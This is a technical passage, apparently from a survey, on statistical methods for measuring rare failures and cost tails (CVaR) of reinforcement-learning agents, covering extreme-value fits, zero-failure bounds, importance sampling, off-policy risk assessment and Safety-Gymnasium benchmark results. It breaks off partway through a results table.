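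For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes had a cost above 20, and the fit gives σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2. At α = 0.001, the plain estimate would be the cost of the single worst episode. The curve fitted to all 100 excesses gives a quantile of 58 and a CVaR of 73.

The extrapolation is very sensitive to ξ. With 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.12, so values of 0 and 0.4 are both plausible. With σ unchanged, the CVaR is 48 if ξ is 0 and 139 if ξ is 0.4.

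A high threshold leaves few excesses to fit, while a low one includes ordinary episodes that don't follow the curve. Troop and colleagues automate the choice with a series of goodness-of-fit tests. Their estimates improved on the plain average for some distributions, but not all. They note that their confidence interval leaves out the error from an imperfect fit. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) develops a correction for the bias.

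A more basic problem for learning agents is that the method assumes the worst episodes are more extreme versions of the moderately bad ones. That is reasonable for a robot that arrives late by varying amounts, but a curve fitted to late deliveries can't predict a fall down the stairs, which has a different cause and may not have happened yet.

### When no failure appears

A test with no failures still gives an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit, which is close to 3/n because ln(0.05) is about −3.

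If an agent completes 20 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 14%. After 100 episodes without a failure, the limit is about 3%, and showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. One failure in n episodes raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The rule also gives a limit on CVaR if the evaluator knows how bad a failure is. Suppose a new robot returns 20 on all of 100 test deliveries, and a fall would return −80. Its fall rate could still be as high as 3%, which would give a CVaR at 0.1 of about −10. To show with 95% confidence that the robot beats B's CVaR of 12, the evaluator needs to show that its fall rate is below 0.8%, which takes about 373 deliveries in a row without a fall.

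The 3/n rule assumes that the test episodes are typical of real use. Evaluators who can't run thousands of episodes can instead target likely failures, but the rule then no longer applies directly.

It also assumes that the evaluator chose the agent before the test. A robot with a 3% fall rate has about a 5% chance of completing 100 deliveries without a fall. If a team tests ten such robots, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 39%.

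### Choosing and reporting on the same episodes

Researchers usually save many copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose ten checkpoints are all as good as A, and a researcher tests each for 100 episodes and reports the best result. On average, the best estimated mean is 18.7, compared with a true value of 16, and the best estimated CVaR at 0.1 is about 7, compared with a true value of −20.

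The error from selection, like the standard error, is ten times larger for CVaR. The chance that at least one checkpoint has no falls and appears to beat B's CVaR is 16%, compared with 1.7% for a single checkpoint. The same error occurs when a researcher picks the best of ten training runs or tunes a risk parameter on the test episodes.

Evaluating the chosen checkpoint on 100 new episodes removes this error, and the average estimate returns to about −20. The new result will usually look worse than the one used to select the checkpoint, but researchers should report it anyway.

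Choosing α after seeing the results has a similar effect. A's true CVaR is worse than B's at every α below 0.5. But in 23% of 100-episode samples, A falls at most twice and appears to beat B at α = 0.3. A researcher who tries several levels and reports the most favourable one will often find such results. Pariente and Indelman's bound offers some protection because, like Huang and colleagues' guarantees, it holds for every α at once.

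### Comparing two agents on the same seeds

Evaluators can sometimes save episodes by testing both agents with the same random seeds, so that both face the same layouts and hazards. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula for a difference in means:

variance with paired seeds = variance with independent seeds − (2/n) × covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two agents' results on the same seed rise and fall together. If the two agents have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, pairing is worth ten times as many runs.

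Sharma tested this in a simulated economy by training government policies with and without a universal basic income on 22 shared seeds. With a training objective that combined output and equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis paired runs by seed and −0.097 to 0.018 when it treated them as independent, so only the paired analysis established that inequality fell. Each seed controlled an entire training run, so the result applies to comparing training methods. To compare two finished policies, the evaluator pairs test episodes instead.

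Sharma's formula is for means, but the shortfall approximation extends it to CVaR. The variance of the difference between two CVaR estimates is about

[Var(S₁) + Var(S₂) − 2 × Cov(S₁, S₂)] / (α² × n),

where S₁ and S₂ are the agents' shortfalls below their own quantiles on the same seed. Pairing therefore helps only if the agents tend to have their worst episodes on the same seeds. High correlation between their ordinary returns isn't enough.

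Suppose an improved version of A avoids half of A's falls and adds no new ones. With 100 episodes, the standard error of the difference in CVaR at 0.1 is 24 with independent seeds and 14 with paired seeds. Getting the same precision without pairing would take about three times as many episodes. Pairing does not improve precision when comparing A with B, because B has no shortfalls to match A's.

Pairing increases the variance if the covariance is negative, as when one robot falls only on wet floors and the other only on dry ones. The increase is small for rare failures. If each robot falls 4% of the time but they never fall on the same seed, the standard error rises from 27.7 to 28.3.

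Two agents run on the same seed can still face different hazards. If the policy and the environment draw from the same stream of random numbers, one extra draw by either agent changes all of its later draws. Giving each source of randomness its own stream prevents this. When bootstrapping a paired comparison, the evaluator should resample whole seeds, calculate both agents' CVaRs from each resample, and then subtract one CVaR from the other. Averaging the worst tenth of the per-seed differences gives a different quantity, because the two agents' worst episodes may come from different seeds.

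## Measuring rare failures with directed tests and logged data

Running complete test episodes is an inefficient way to study rare failures, because most episodes never reach a situation where a failure could occur. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) started with a simulated robot dog that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator needs an average of about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

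An evaluator who can control the test conditions or choose where the agent starts can learn far more from each run. If the evaluator can't run the new agent, there may still be records of an older agent.

### Testing dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use. To correct for this, it weights each result by the probability of its condition in real use divided by its probability in the test.

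Suppose the floor is wet on 5% of robot A's trips, and A falls on 80% of the wet trips and never on dry ones. Its overall fall rate is then the usual 4%. A hundred ordinary test trips would include only about five wet floors, so the evaluator wets the floor with probability 0.5 instead:

- A wet trip gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and a dry trip gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.
- If 50 of 100 trips are wet and A falls on 40 of them, the estimated fall rate is 40 × 0.1/100 = 4%.
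- For CVaR at 0.1, the evaluator sorts the trips from worst to best and adds up their weights, each divided by 100, until the total reaches 0.1. The weighted average of those trips is −20, the true value.

The standard error of this CVaR is about 5 points, compared with 20 for 100 ordinary trips. Matching that precision would take about 1,600 ordinary trips.

The saving is this large only because every fall happens on a wet floor. If A instead fell on 61% of wet trips and 1% of dry ones, it would still fall on 4% overall, but the saving would be smaller. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best allocation, which tests each condition in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its failure probability. Here, that means wetting the floor on 29% of test trips, which saves a little over half of the trips. Using the failure probability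 without the square root would make 76% of the trips wet, but the estimate would be exactly as imprecise as with ordinary testing, because the rare falls on dry floors would each have a weight of 4.

A bad guess about where the agent fails can be much worse than no guess. Suppose A falls on 80% of wet trips and 1% of dry ones, but the evaluator believes that dry floors are safe and wets the floor 99% of the time. The true fall rate is 4.95%. In 99% of such tests with 100 trips, no dry fall occurs and the estimate is around 4%. In the other 1%, a dry fall with a weight of 95 adds 95 percentage points to the estimate. The estimates average to the true rate, but nearly every test gives one that is too low. Reserving some trips for conditions at their ordinary frequencies prevents this by limiting the weights. If a fifth of the trips are reserved, no weight can exceed 5.

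Evaluators often check the weights with the effective sample size, which is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. He and colleagues tested a real robot arm in 50 weighted trials with an effective sample size of only 12.44. They estimated a failure rate of 3.7% for their method and 8.5% for the closest alternative, but they describe these estimates as imprecise. A low effective sample size indicates uneven weights, but it does not directly measure precision. In the first wet-floor test, it is about 55, yet the test measures the fall rate as precisely as 1,600 ordinary trips would.

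### Searching for failures

A good agent fails so rarely that an evaluator may not know which conditions are dangerous. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues addressed this by using records from earlier in training, when the agent fails more frequently and often in related ways. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

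They tried this on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The table gives the number of episodes each approach needed. The search figures are medians over five agents, and a reliable estimate is one that falls within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | Directed testing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
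| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate reliably, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate reliably, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The directed search found a humanoid failure in about 33 attempts, but the humanoid fails only once in 110,000 ordinary episodes. Finding a failure this way therefore gives very little information about how often failures occur. A robot that falls on every wet floor and one that falls only when an object is lying on a particular stair might both fail on the first directed attempt.

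Estimating the rate is also harder than finding a failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. If the predictor gives one kind of failure too low a probability, the estimated rate will usually be too low, as with the dry floors. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the finished agent fails in ways that look nothing like the earlier failures. They suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones and using the random estimate if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

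Directed testing also helped in choosing between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed under random testing, so an evaluator relying on random testing could only have picked among those 36 at random. The directed estimates led to a version that was more than three times as robust.

That method controls only the starting conditions. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses sampling that depends on the current state, so the test can keep steering towards failure throughout an episode. On four systems, its estimates of failure probability were more accurate than those from ordinary sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

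In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language models, which can fail on a fixed prompt purely through the random choice of words. They train an altered copy of a model to produce a rare event more often, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They tested this on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the computation needed to train the copy.

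The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, 95% of estimates for these very rare events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not to rank two similar agents. Long outputs make estimation harder because the weight is the product of the two models' probability ratios for every word. If the original model is 5% more likely than the copy to choose each word of a 200-word output, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

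### Tail-Influence Sampling

All of these tests run each episode to its end. Some simulators can also start an agent in any state and sample just the next step, so the evaluator has to choose which steps to sample. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) show how to make this choice for a fixed policy in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*.

In this method, each test is a query, which is one random draw of the reward and next state for a given state and action. The evaluator estimates the probabilities of each transition separately, then works backwards from the end of the episode to calculate the full distribution of returns and its CVaR.

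Suppose a robot serves one of ten buildings each day, chosen at random. In nine of them, its return is 30 or 60 with equal probability. In the tenth, its return is 50 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Every building has a mean return of 45 and a variance of 225, and the robot visits them equally often, so there is no reason to favor one for testing based on these numbers. But the worst 10% of days consists of the 1% that return 0 and another 9% that return 30, which gives a CVaR of 27. Returns of 30 occur on 45% of days, so a small error in their estimated frequency doesn't change the CVaR, and only the failure rate in the tenth building matters. With 1,000 queries available, using them all in that building gives a CVaR estimate with a tenth of the variance of one that uses 100 in each building.

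Tail-Influence Sampling finds such transitions automatically:

1. **Pilot.** Query every transition the same small number of times. Fit a provisional model and calculate the return at which the tail begins.
2. **Influence score.** For each pilot draw, calculate how much the CVaR estimate would change if that outcome were slightly more common. Add up this effect over every stage of the episode where the transition can occur. The transition's score, σ, is the standard deviation of these effects across its draws.
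3. **Allocation.** A transition with n queries contributes about σ²/n to the variance of the CVaR estimate. The total is smallest when n is proportional to σ, so a transition with three times the score gets three times the queries. A small part of the budget goes equally to all transitions, in case the pilot missed something.
4. **Estimate.** Discard the pilot draws, fit the model again to the new queries, and calculate CVaR.

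The method's weak point is its pilot, which can miss rare returns of 0. In an experiment with the same structure as the ten buildings and 100 queries per building, the method had 22% of the mean squared error of an even split. But when the researchers spread the returns of 0 equally over all ten buildings, so that each returned 0 only 1% of the time, its error was 5.4 times that of an even split. A pilot of 40 queries missed these returns in two-thirds of cases, and the method gave too few further queries to the buildings where this happened.

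As a safeguard, an "anchored" version averages the influence-based shares with shares proportional to how often the agent visits each transition. If a transition gets 1% of the queries by influence and 20% by visitation, the anchored version gives it 10.5%. Every transition gets at least half the share that either rule would give it, so the main part of the variance is at most twice that of the better rule. Averaging doesn't help if the agent rarely visits a transition and the pilot misses it.

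Bourigault and colleagues tested the original version on CliffWalking, where an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and slips sideways on two-thirds of its moves. The budget averaged 400 queries for each of the task's 149 transitions, which took as many steps as 2,980 complete episodes. For the same number of steps, the mean squared error was 76% lower than with complete episodes, so the typical error was about half as large. Splitting the queries evenly gave 27 times the squared error of complete episodes, so being able to query any transition helps little without a good allocation.

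They also tested workflows in which a language model picks one of eight answers to a financial question and then repeatedly reviews its choice. With six calls per run and the same number of queries for both methods, the anchored version's squared error for Phi-4-mini was 2.4 times lower than that of complete runs in one workflow and 3.4 times lower in another. But for Qwen3-4B, complete runs had about half the squared error of the anchored version. Qwen3-4B behaved almost deterministically, so its rare mistakes seldom appeared in the pilot.

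### When CVaR and the mean move together

The gains on financial questions did not come from targeting the tail. Bourigault and colleagues also tried a blend of visitation and influence on the mean return, which ignores the tail. In the six-call tests, this blend did significantly better than the anchored version in 9 of 12 settings and significantly worse in none.

Their explanation is a simple formula. Let x* be the highest possible return. If the probability of a return below x* is smaller than α, then

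CVaR = (E[R] − (1 − α) × x*)/α.

For robot A at α = 0.1, this gives (16 − 0.9 × 20)/0.1 = −20. The tail contains every fall, and every episode outside it returns exactly 20, so the mean and CVaR contain the same information. Each point lost from the mean lowers CVaR by 10 points, so the standard error of A's CVaR is ten times that of its mean.

This also affects comparisons between agents. If two agents have the same highest return and both fall short of it in fewer than 10% of episodes, CVaR at 0.1 must rank them in the same order as the mean, so the second number adds no evidence about which agent is better. Using a smaller α or reporting the frequency and severity of failures can show differences that the mean does not. The formula doesn't apply to a comparison of A with B, because B always returns 12 and never reaches A's 20. It also fails when ordinary returns vary, as they do for a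 robot that is often a few minutes late.

An evaluator can tell which case applies by using the pilot to calculate the query shares for CVaR and for the mean, then measuring the distance between them. Bourigault and colleagues used the anchored version when the typical distance was at least 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mean-based blend otherwise. Using this rule, they chose the better method, or one statistically tied with it, in 141 of 148 cases.

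Tail-Influence Sampling requires a simulator or workflow that has a manageable number of states and that the evaluator can query at chosen points. A language-model workflow qualifies only if each prompt contains everything the next response depends on. If the simulator is accurate but slow, a simpler model may be enough to rule out dangerous options. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) derives bounds on a policy's true CVaR from simulations of a simplified model. But a hospital can't restart a patient from a chosen state, and it may not want to try a new treatment policy before it has some idea of the risk.

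### Estimating risk from logged data

Off-policy risk assessment estimates the risk of a new policy from records of an old one. It uses importance sampling again, but the weights now correct for the agent's actions instead of the test conditions. At each step, the evaluator divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's probability of taking it. The weight w of an episode is the product of these ratios. The estimated probability that the new policy returns x or less is

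(1/n) × the sum of w over all logged episodes with a return of x or less.

Repeating this for every x gives the whole return distribution, from which the evaluator can calculate any risk measure.

For example, suppose an old robot took A's shortcut on a random 20% of its trips and B's long route on the rest, and the new policy always takes the shortcut. Shortcut trips get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the others get 0. If 1,000 logged trips include 200 shortcut trips, eight of which ended in falls, the estimated fall rate is 8 × 5/1,000 = 4% and the estimated CVaR at 0.1 is −20, without any new trips near the stairs.

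The evaluator should add up the weights of the bad episodes rather than subtract the weighted share of the good ones from 1. If the log happened to include 220 shortcuts and nine falls, the direct estimate would be 4.5%. The 211 successful shortcuts would have a total weight of 1,055, so subtraction would give a fall rate of −5.5%. In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in a task with costs, where adding up the weights of the high-cost episodes gave much better CVaR estimates.

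The error in the estimated distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Huang and colleagues first proved this rate for single decisions, then extended it to whole episodes in a 2022 paper. The error is roughly proportional to √(E[w²]/n), and with enough data, no method can reduce the worst-case error below this by more than a constant factor. In the example, E[w²] is 0.2 × 25 = 5, so 1,000 logged trips give about the same accuracy as 200 trips with the new policy.

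The average squared weight can grow exponentially with episode length. Suppose the new policy is deterministic and the old one took the same action 90% of the time at each step. An episode gets a nonzero weight only if all of its actions match, which happens in 35% of ten-step episodes, 0.5% of 50-step episodes, and fewer than one in a billion 200-step episodes. A log of a million 200-step episodes would almost certainly contain none that the evaluator could use, even though the two policies agree 90% of the time.

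A doubly robust estimator reduces this problem by starting from a model's prediction of the return distribution and using the weighted data only to correct its errors, so the weights matter less when the model is better. Huang and colleagues tested this in 2022 on a cliff-walking task and a diabetes-treatment simulator, both with 200 steps per episode. Doubly robust estimates were more accurate than those from importance sampling alone in every case. With very little data, the model's uncorrected prediction was sometimes more accurate than both. Their worst-case bound for the method still grows exponentially with episode length because it must hold even when the model is bad.

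**Missing actions.** If the old policy never took an action that the new one would take, the log contains no evidence about that action's results. Suppose the old robot always took the long route, and the new policy chooses between the long route and the shortcut with equal probability. Every logged trip returned 12 and gets a weight of 0.5. The average weight is then 0.5 instead of 1, which shows that half of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the log.

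Evaluators often rescale the weights to average 1, because this reduces variance. Here, rescaling would remove the only warning sign. The estimated CVaR would be 12 instead of the true −6.4, and more data from the same robot would never correct it. Without rescaling, the evaluator would conclude that half of the distribution is unknown. Since this is more than the 10% that CVaR averages, the guaranteed CVaR is the worst return the evaluator considers possible.

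A model can fill the gap, but the estimate then depends on assumptions that the operator can't check against the log. The operator can instead have the old robot take the shortcut on a random 1% of trips, if that is safe enough, and record the probability of each choice. Each shortcut trip would then have a weight of 50 under the new policy, so the estimate would need many trips, but it would at least include the falls.

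## Limits met on average and limits met in the worst episodes

Most cost-constrained agents train under a limit on mean episodic cost, and most papers report only the mean. An agent can meet such a limit and still have some very costly episodes.

### What a limit on the mean allows

The example policy from Tetteh and Fleming costs 100 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest, so its mean cost is 10 and its CVaR at 0.1 is 100. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can account for at most all of the cost, so the CVaR at 0.1 is at most ten times the mean, and the example reaches that maximum. With a budget of 25, a policy can meet the mean limit and still have a CVaR of 250. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* derives the same upper bound, the budget divided by α.

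Because the CVaR can be at most ten times the mean cost, any policy with a mean of 2.5 or less must be tail-safe at a budget of 25. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* trains agents on the CVaR of cost but reports only mean costs. For a simulated humanoid with a speed limit, the mean is 0.00, so the agent must be tail-safe. On the navigation task PointGoal1, the mean is 16.9, so the CVaR could be anywhere from 16.9 to 169.

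A Lagrangian method sets its cost penalty from the mean alone, so it would lower the penalty for the example policy, whose mean is 15 below the budget. If it used the CVaR, which is 75 above the budget, it would raise the penalty. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* sets the penalty from the CVaR of recent episodes' costs. An earlier method, WCSAC, uses the CVaR predicted by the critic, so its penalty can stay too low if the critic underestimates the tail.

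### Four different promises

A claim that an agent keeps to its budget d can mean any of four things:

- its average cost is at most d;
- its cost CVaR at level α is at most d;
- its chance of exceeding d in an episode is at most ε;
- its cost is at most d in every episode.

Here are five invented policies, for a budget of 25:

| Episode costs | Mean | CVaR at 0.1 | Chance of exceeding 25 | Highest cost |
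|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 in 95% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 24.7 | 26 | 95% | 26 |
| 1,000 in 5%, otherwise 0 | 50 | 500 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 100 in 10%, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 in 2%, otherwise 0 | 2 | 20 | 2% | 100 |
| Always 25 | 25 | 25 | 0% | 25 |

The policy that nearly always costs 26 meets the mean limit and nothing else. The one that occasionally costs 1,000 meets only a 10% limit on the chance of exceeding the budget. So neither of these two limits implies the other. A CVaR limit implies both, if α and ε are equal, and it usually leaves some margin. If costs in the tail follow an exponential distribution and the CVaR at 0.1 exactly equals the budget, only 3.7% of episodes exceed it. (*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* gives a formula for this, but prints 1 − α where its own definition of CVaR requires α.)

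The phrase "with high probability" can make it unclear whether a guarantee covers average cost or the cost of each episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy run during learning meets the limit on expected cost. The probability refers to the randomness of learning, and the paper makes clear that single episodes can still go over budget.

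*Saute RL* (2022) is designed to keep every episode within budget. The agent's state includes the remaining share of the budget, and a penalty replaces the task reward once the agent exceeds the budget. Even so, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues report in *SteinGate* (2026) that when they trained such an agent for 10 million steps on PointGoal1, only 56% of its episodes in the last fifth of training were within budget.

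Researchers often check only whether the average cost is within the limit. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent safe on a task if its cost divided by the budget averages below 1 over 20 test episodes, three training runs and three budgets. An agent that scored 0.5 at two budgets and 1.9 at the third would average 0.97 and count as safe. Their method is safe on 35 of 38 tasks by this standard. They also prove a bound on the chance that an episode exceeds the budget, but they don't report in their main results how often that happened.

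*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) constrains the CVaR of quantities such as a robot's speed but reports the mean cost over the last ten episodes. A sample of ten episodes has a 35% chance of including none from the worst 10%.

### The cost tails of standard methods

Safety-Gymnasium is a widely used benchmark of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. In its navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal, press the right button or push an object while avoiding hazards, and each violation adds 1 to the cost. In its locomotion tasks, a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, and each time step above the limit adds 1 to the cost.

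Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms that limit mean cost on three of the navigation tasks, with a budget of 25. Three of the algorithms were Lagrangian methods (SAC, TRPO and PPO). The other two were FOCOPS and CPO, which restrict how far each update can move the policy. The researchers ran each trained policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, calculated its CVaR at 0.1, and averaged the results over training runs.

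| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Cost CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
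| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

None of these results is tail-safe. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But only CPO was safe on average and unsafe in the tail, with a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. The other eight results exceed even the mean limit that the algorithms were supposed to enforce, so they show a failure to meet that limit more than a weakness in the limit itself. In a later test on PointPush1, SAC-Lagrangian was also safe on average but unsafe in the tail, with a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76.

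### Tighter constraints in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter or tail-aware constraint, in 38 single-seed training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) trains a critic to predict future violations. In its gated versions, the agent pursues return only in states that the critic considers safe, and otherwise tries to reduce the predicted violations.
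- Budget as state (4 runs) follows *Saute RL*.
- The tail-driven Lagrangian (12 runs) sets the penalty from the costs of the ten most recent episodes, using either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- The quantile critic (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, and penalises the agent for the highest ones.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, their return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero, while their cost CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two Lagrangian and quantile families had returns near zero and CVaRs of 200 to 420.

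These agents gave up return without gaining safety, which suggests that training went wrong rather than that they made an ordinary trade-off. A robot that parked on a clear patch of floor would also have a return near zero, but it would have no cost. Tetteh and Fleming don't isolate the cause, though they suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot has to visit. Noise is another possible cause for the tail-driven Lagrangian. Its penalty depends heavily on luck because the CVaR at 0.1 of ten episodes is the cost of the worst one.

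### The contrast with locomotion

The researchers also tested OQ-SAC, which penalises the predicted cost tail and favours uncertain but promising actions when exploring. They compared it with standard methods on eight tasks, usually with three training runs each.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
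| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

The first four tasks are locomotion tasks, and OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three of them. On Walker2d, one run in five was not tail-safe, with a CVaR of 28.3. No method was tail-safe on any of the four navigation tasks.

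OQ-SAC's special features did not matter much. A variant that penalised the mean predicted cost instead of the tail was also tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two locomotion tasks where SAC-Lagrangian had the worst tails. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on both when the researchers trained it with a lower budget (10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper) and tested it against 25, though they used only one seed. The ceiling on CVaR explains why lowering the budget can work. Meeting a training budget of 5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 50, and meeting a budget of 2.5 would guarantee tail safety.

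### Held return

A tail-safe policy can be useless. On Ant, WCSAC had a cost CVaR of only 4.5, but its return was −683. Tetteh and Fleming therefore compare tails at held return, meaning between policies with similar mean returns on the same task. They call a tail controllable at held return if the tested policies include a tail-safe one with a return comparable to that of a policy with a worse tail. (Pareto comparison extends this idea to policies with different returns.)

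They set no numerical tolerance for "comparable" because reward scales differ between tasks. A percentage tolerance would avoid that problem, though the percentage chosen affects which methods pass. OQ-SAC's return is 12% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's on HalfCheetah and 25% lower on Hopper, so it would fail a 10% tolerance on both tasks. The variant that penalises mean cost would pass on both, with returns of 2,948 and 1,246. Evaluators should set the tolerance before they see the results.

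### Safe, high-return episodes as a signal

Tetteh and Fleming propose checking how often a policy's episodes both stay within budget and earn high returns. In 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget every time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time on Walker2d, with median returns above 2,900 in those episodes. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes stayed within budget, though some of those had high returns. On PointGoal2, the episodes that stayed within budget had returns near zero.

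Part of this pattern follows from the definition of tail safety. If 10% or more of a policy's episodes exceed the budget, every episode in the worst tenth exceeds it, and so does the CVaR. A tail-safe policy must therefore keep more than 90% of its episodes within budget. The signal would be more useful if it could predict, from an ordinary agent's episodes, whether a stricter method will succeed.

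Chemingui and colleagues' comparison of CPO with their own method, SteinGate, allows a rough test. SteinGate switches from pursuing return to reducing cost whenever recent episode costs look too different from a chosen safe distribution. The returns below are averages over episodes that stayed within budget.

| Task | CPO: within budget | CPO: return | SteinGate: within budget | SteinGate: return |
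|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26% | 19.2 | 99% | 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 26% | 22.9 | 100% | 12.7 |
| CarCircle1 | 58% | 18.2 | 100% | 16.8 |
| PointCircle1 | 78% | 47.2 | 99% | 46.2 |

SteinGate's return was roughly half of CPO's on the tasks where CPO was within budget in about a quarter of episodes, and over 90% of CPO's on the tasks where CPO was within budget in more than half. This fits the proposed signal, and all four are navigation tasks. But four tasks are very few, and CPO's safe episodes on the goal tasks may just be the ones with easy layouts.

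These figures also don't show that SteinGate is tail-safe. The method caps each episode's cost at the budget, so it treats a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 1,000. On PointGoal1, 1.3% of its episodes exceeded the budget. If the other episodes in the worst tenth cost 10 each, the episodes over budget could average at most about 125 for the CVaR to stay within 25.

Tetteh and Fleming themselves found limits to the signal when they varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run per setting. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were safe and their mean return was 28.0, but the CVaR was 40.9. With two hazards, 94% were safe, but the return was −0.4 and the CVaR was 116. The six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177.

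### How far the results generalise

Each CVaR in the study averages only ten episodes. This matters for borderline results such as the Walker2d run at 28.3, which would have been tail-safe if the cost of one of its ten worst episodes had been 33 lower. The small sample can't explain CVaRs of 110 or more. The small number of training runs is a bigger concern, since most results use three and the study of tighter constraints used one per configuration.

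The study also can't separate the type of task from the way its costs arise, because the tail was controllable in every locomotion task and in none of the navigation tasks. A runner can avoid all cost by going slightly slower, while a navigating robot may have hazards between it and the goal.

Experiments by Tangri and Calliess suggest that the source of the cost matters more than the type of task. They trained a simulated ant to run on a limited battery, so that movement itself used up the budget. Their method kept the chance of exceeding the budget below 2% in all 30 runs, but its return was 81, compared with 1,321 for an unconstrained agent. This is a locomotion task, and return still collapsed. (Their method is deliberately conservative, which accounts for some of the loss. CPO, trained to limit the same probability, had a return of 203 but exceeded the budget in 3% of episodes.)

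### A study that reached a different result

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) also measured the CVaR of episodic cost on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They shortened episodes to 400 steps, made each step cover more simulated time, and set the budget at 10. They trained each agent ten times, for 5 million steps each time, and tested every policy for 100 episodes. Tetteh and Fleming adapted this paper's method, ORAC, to make OQ-SAC.

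| Task | Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
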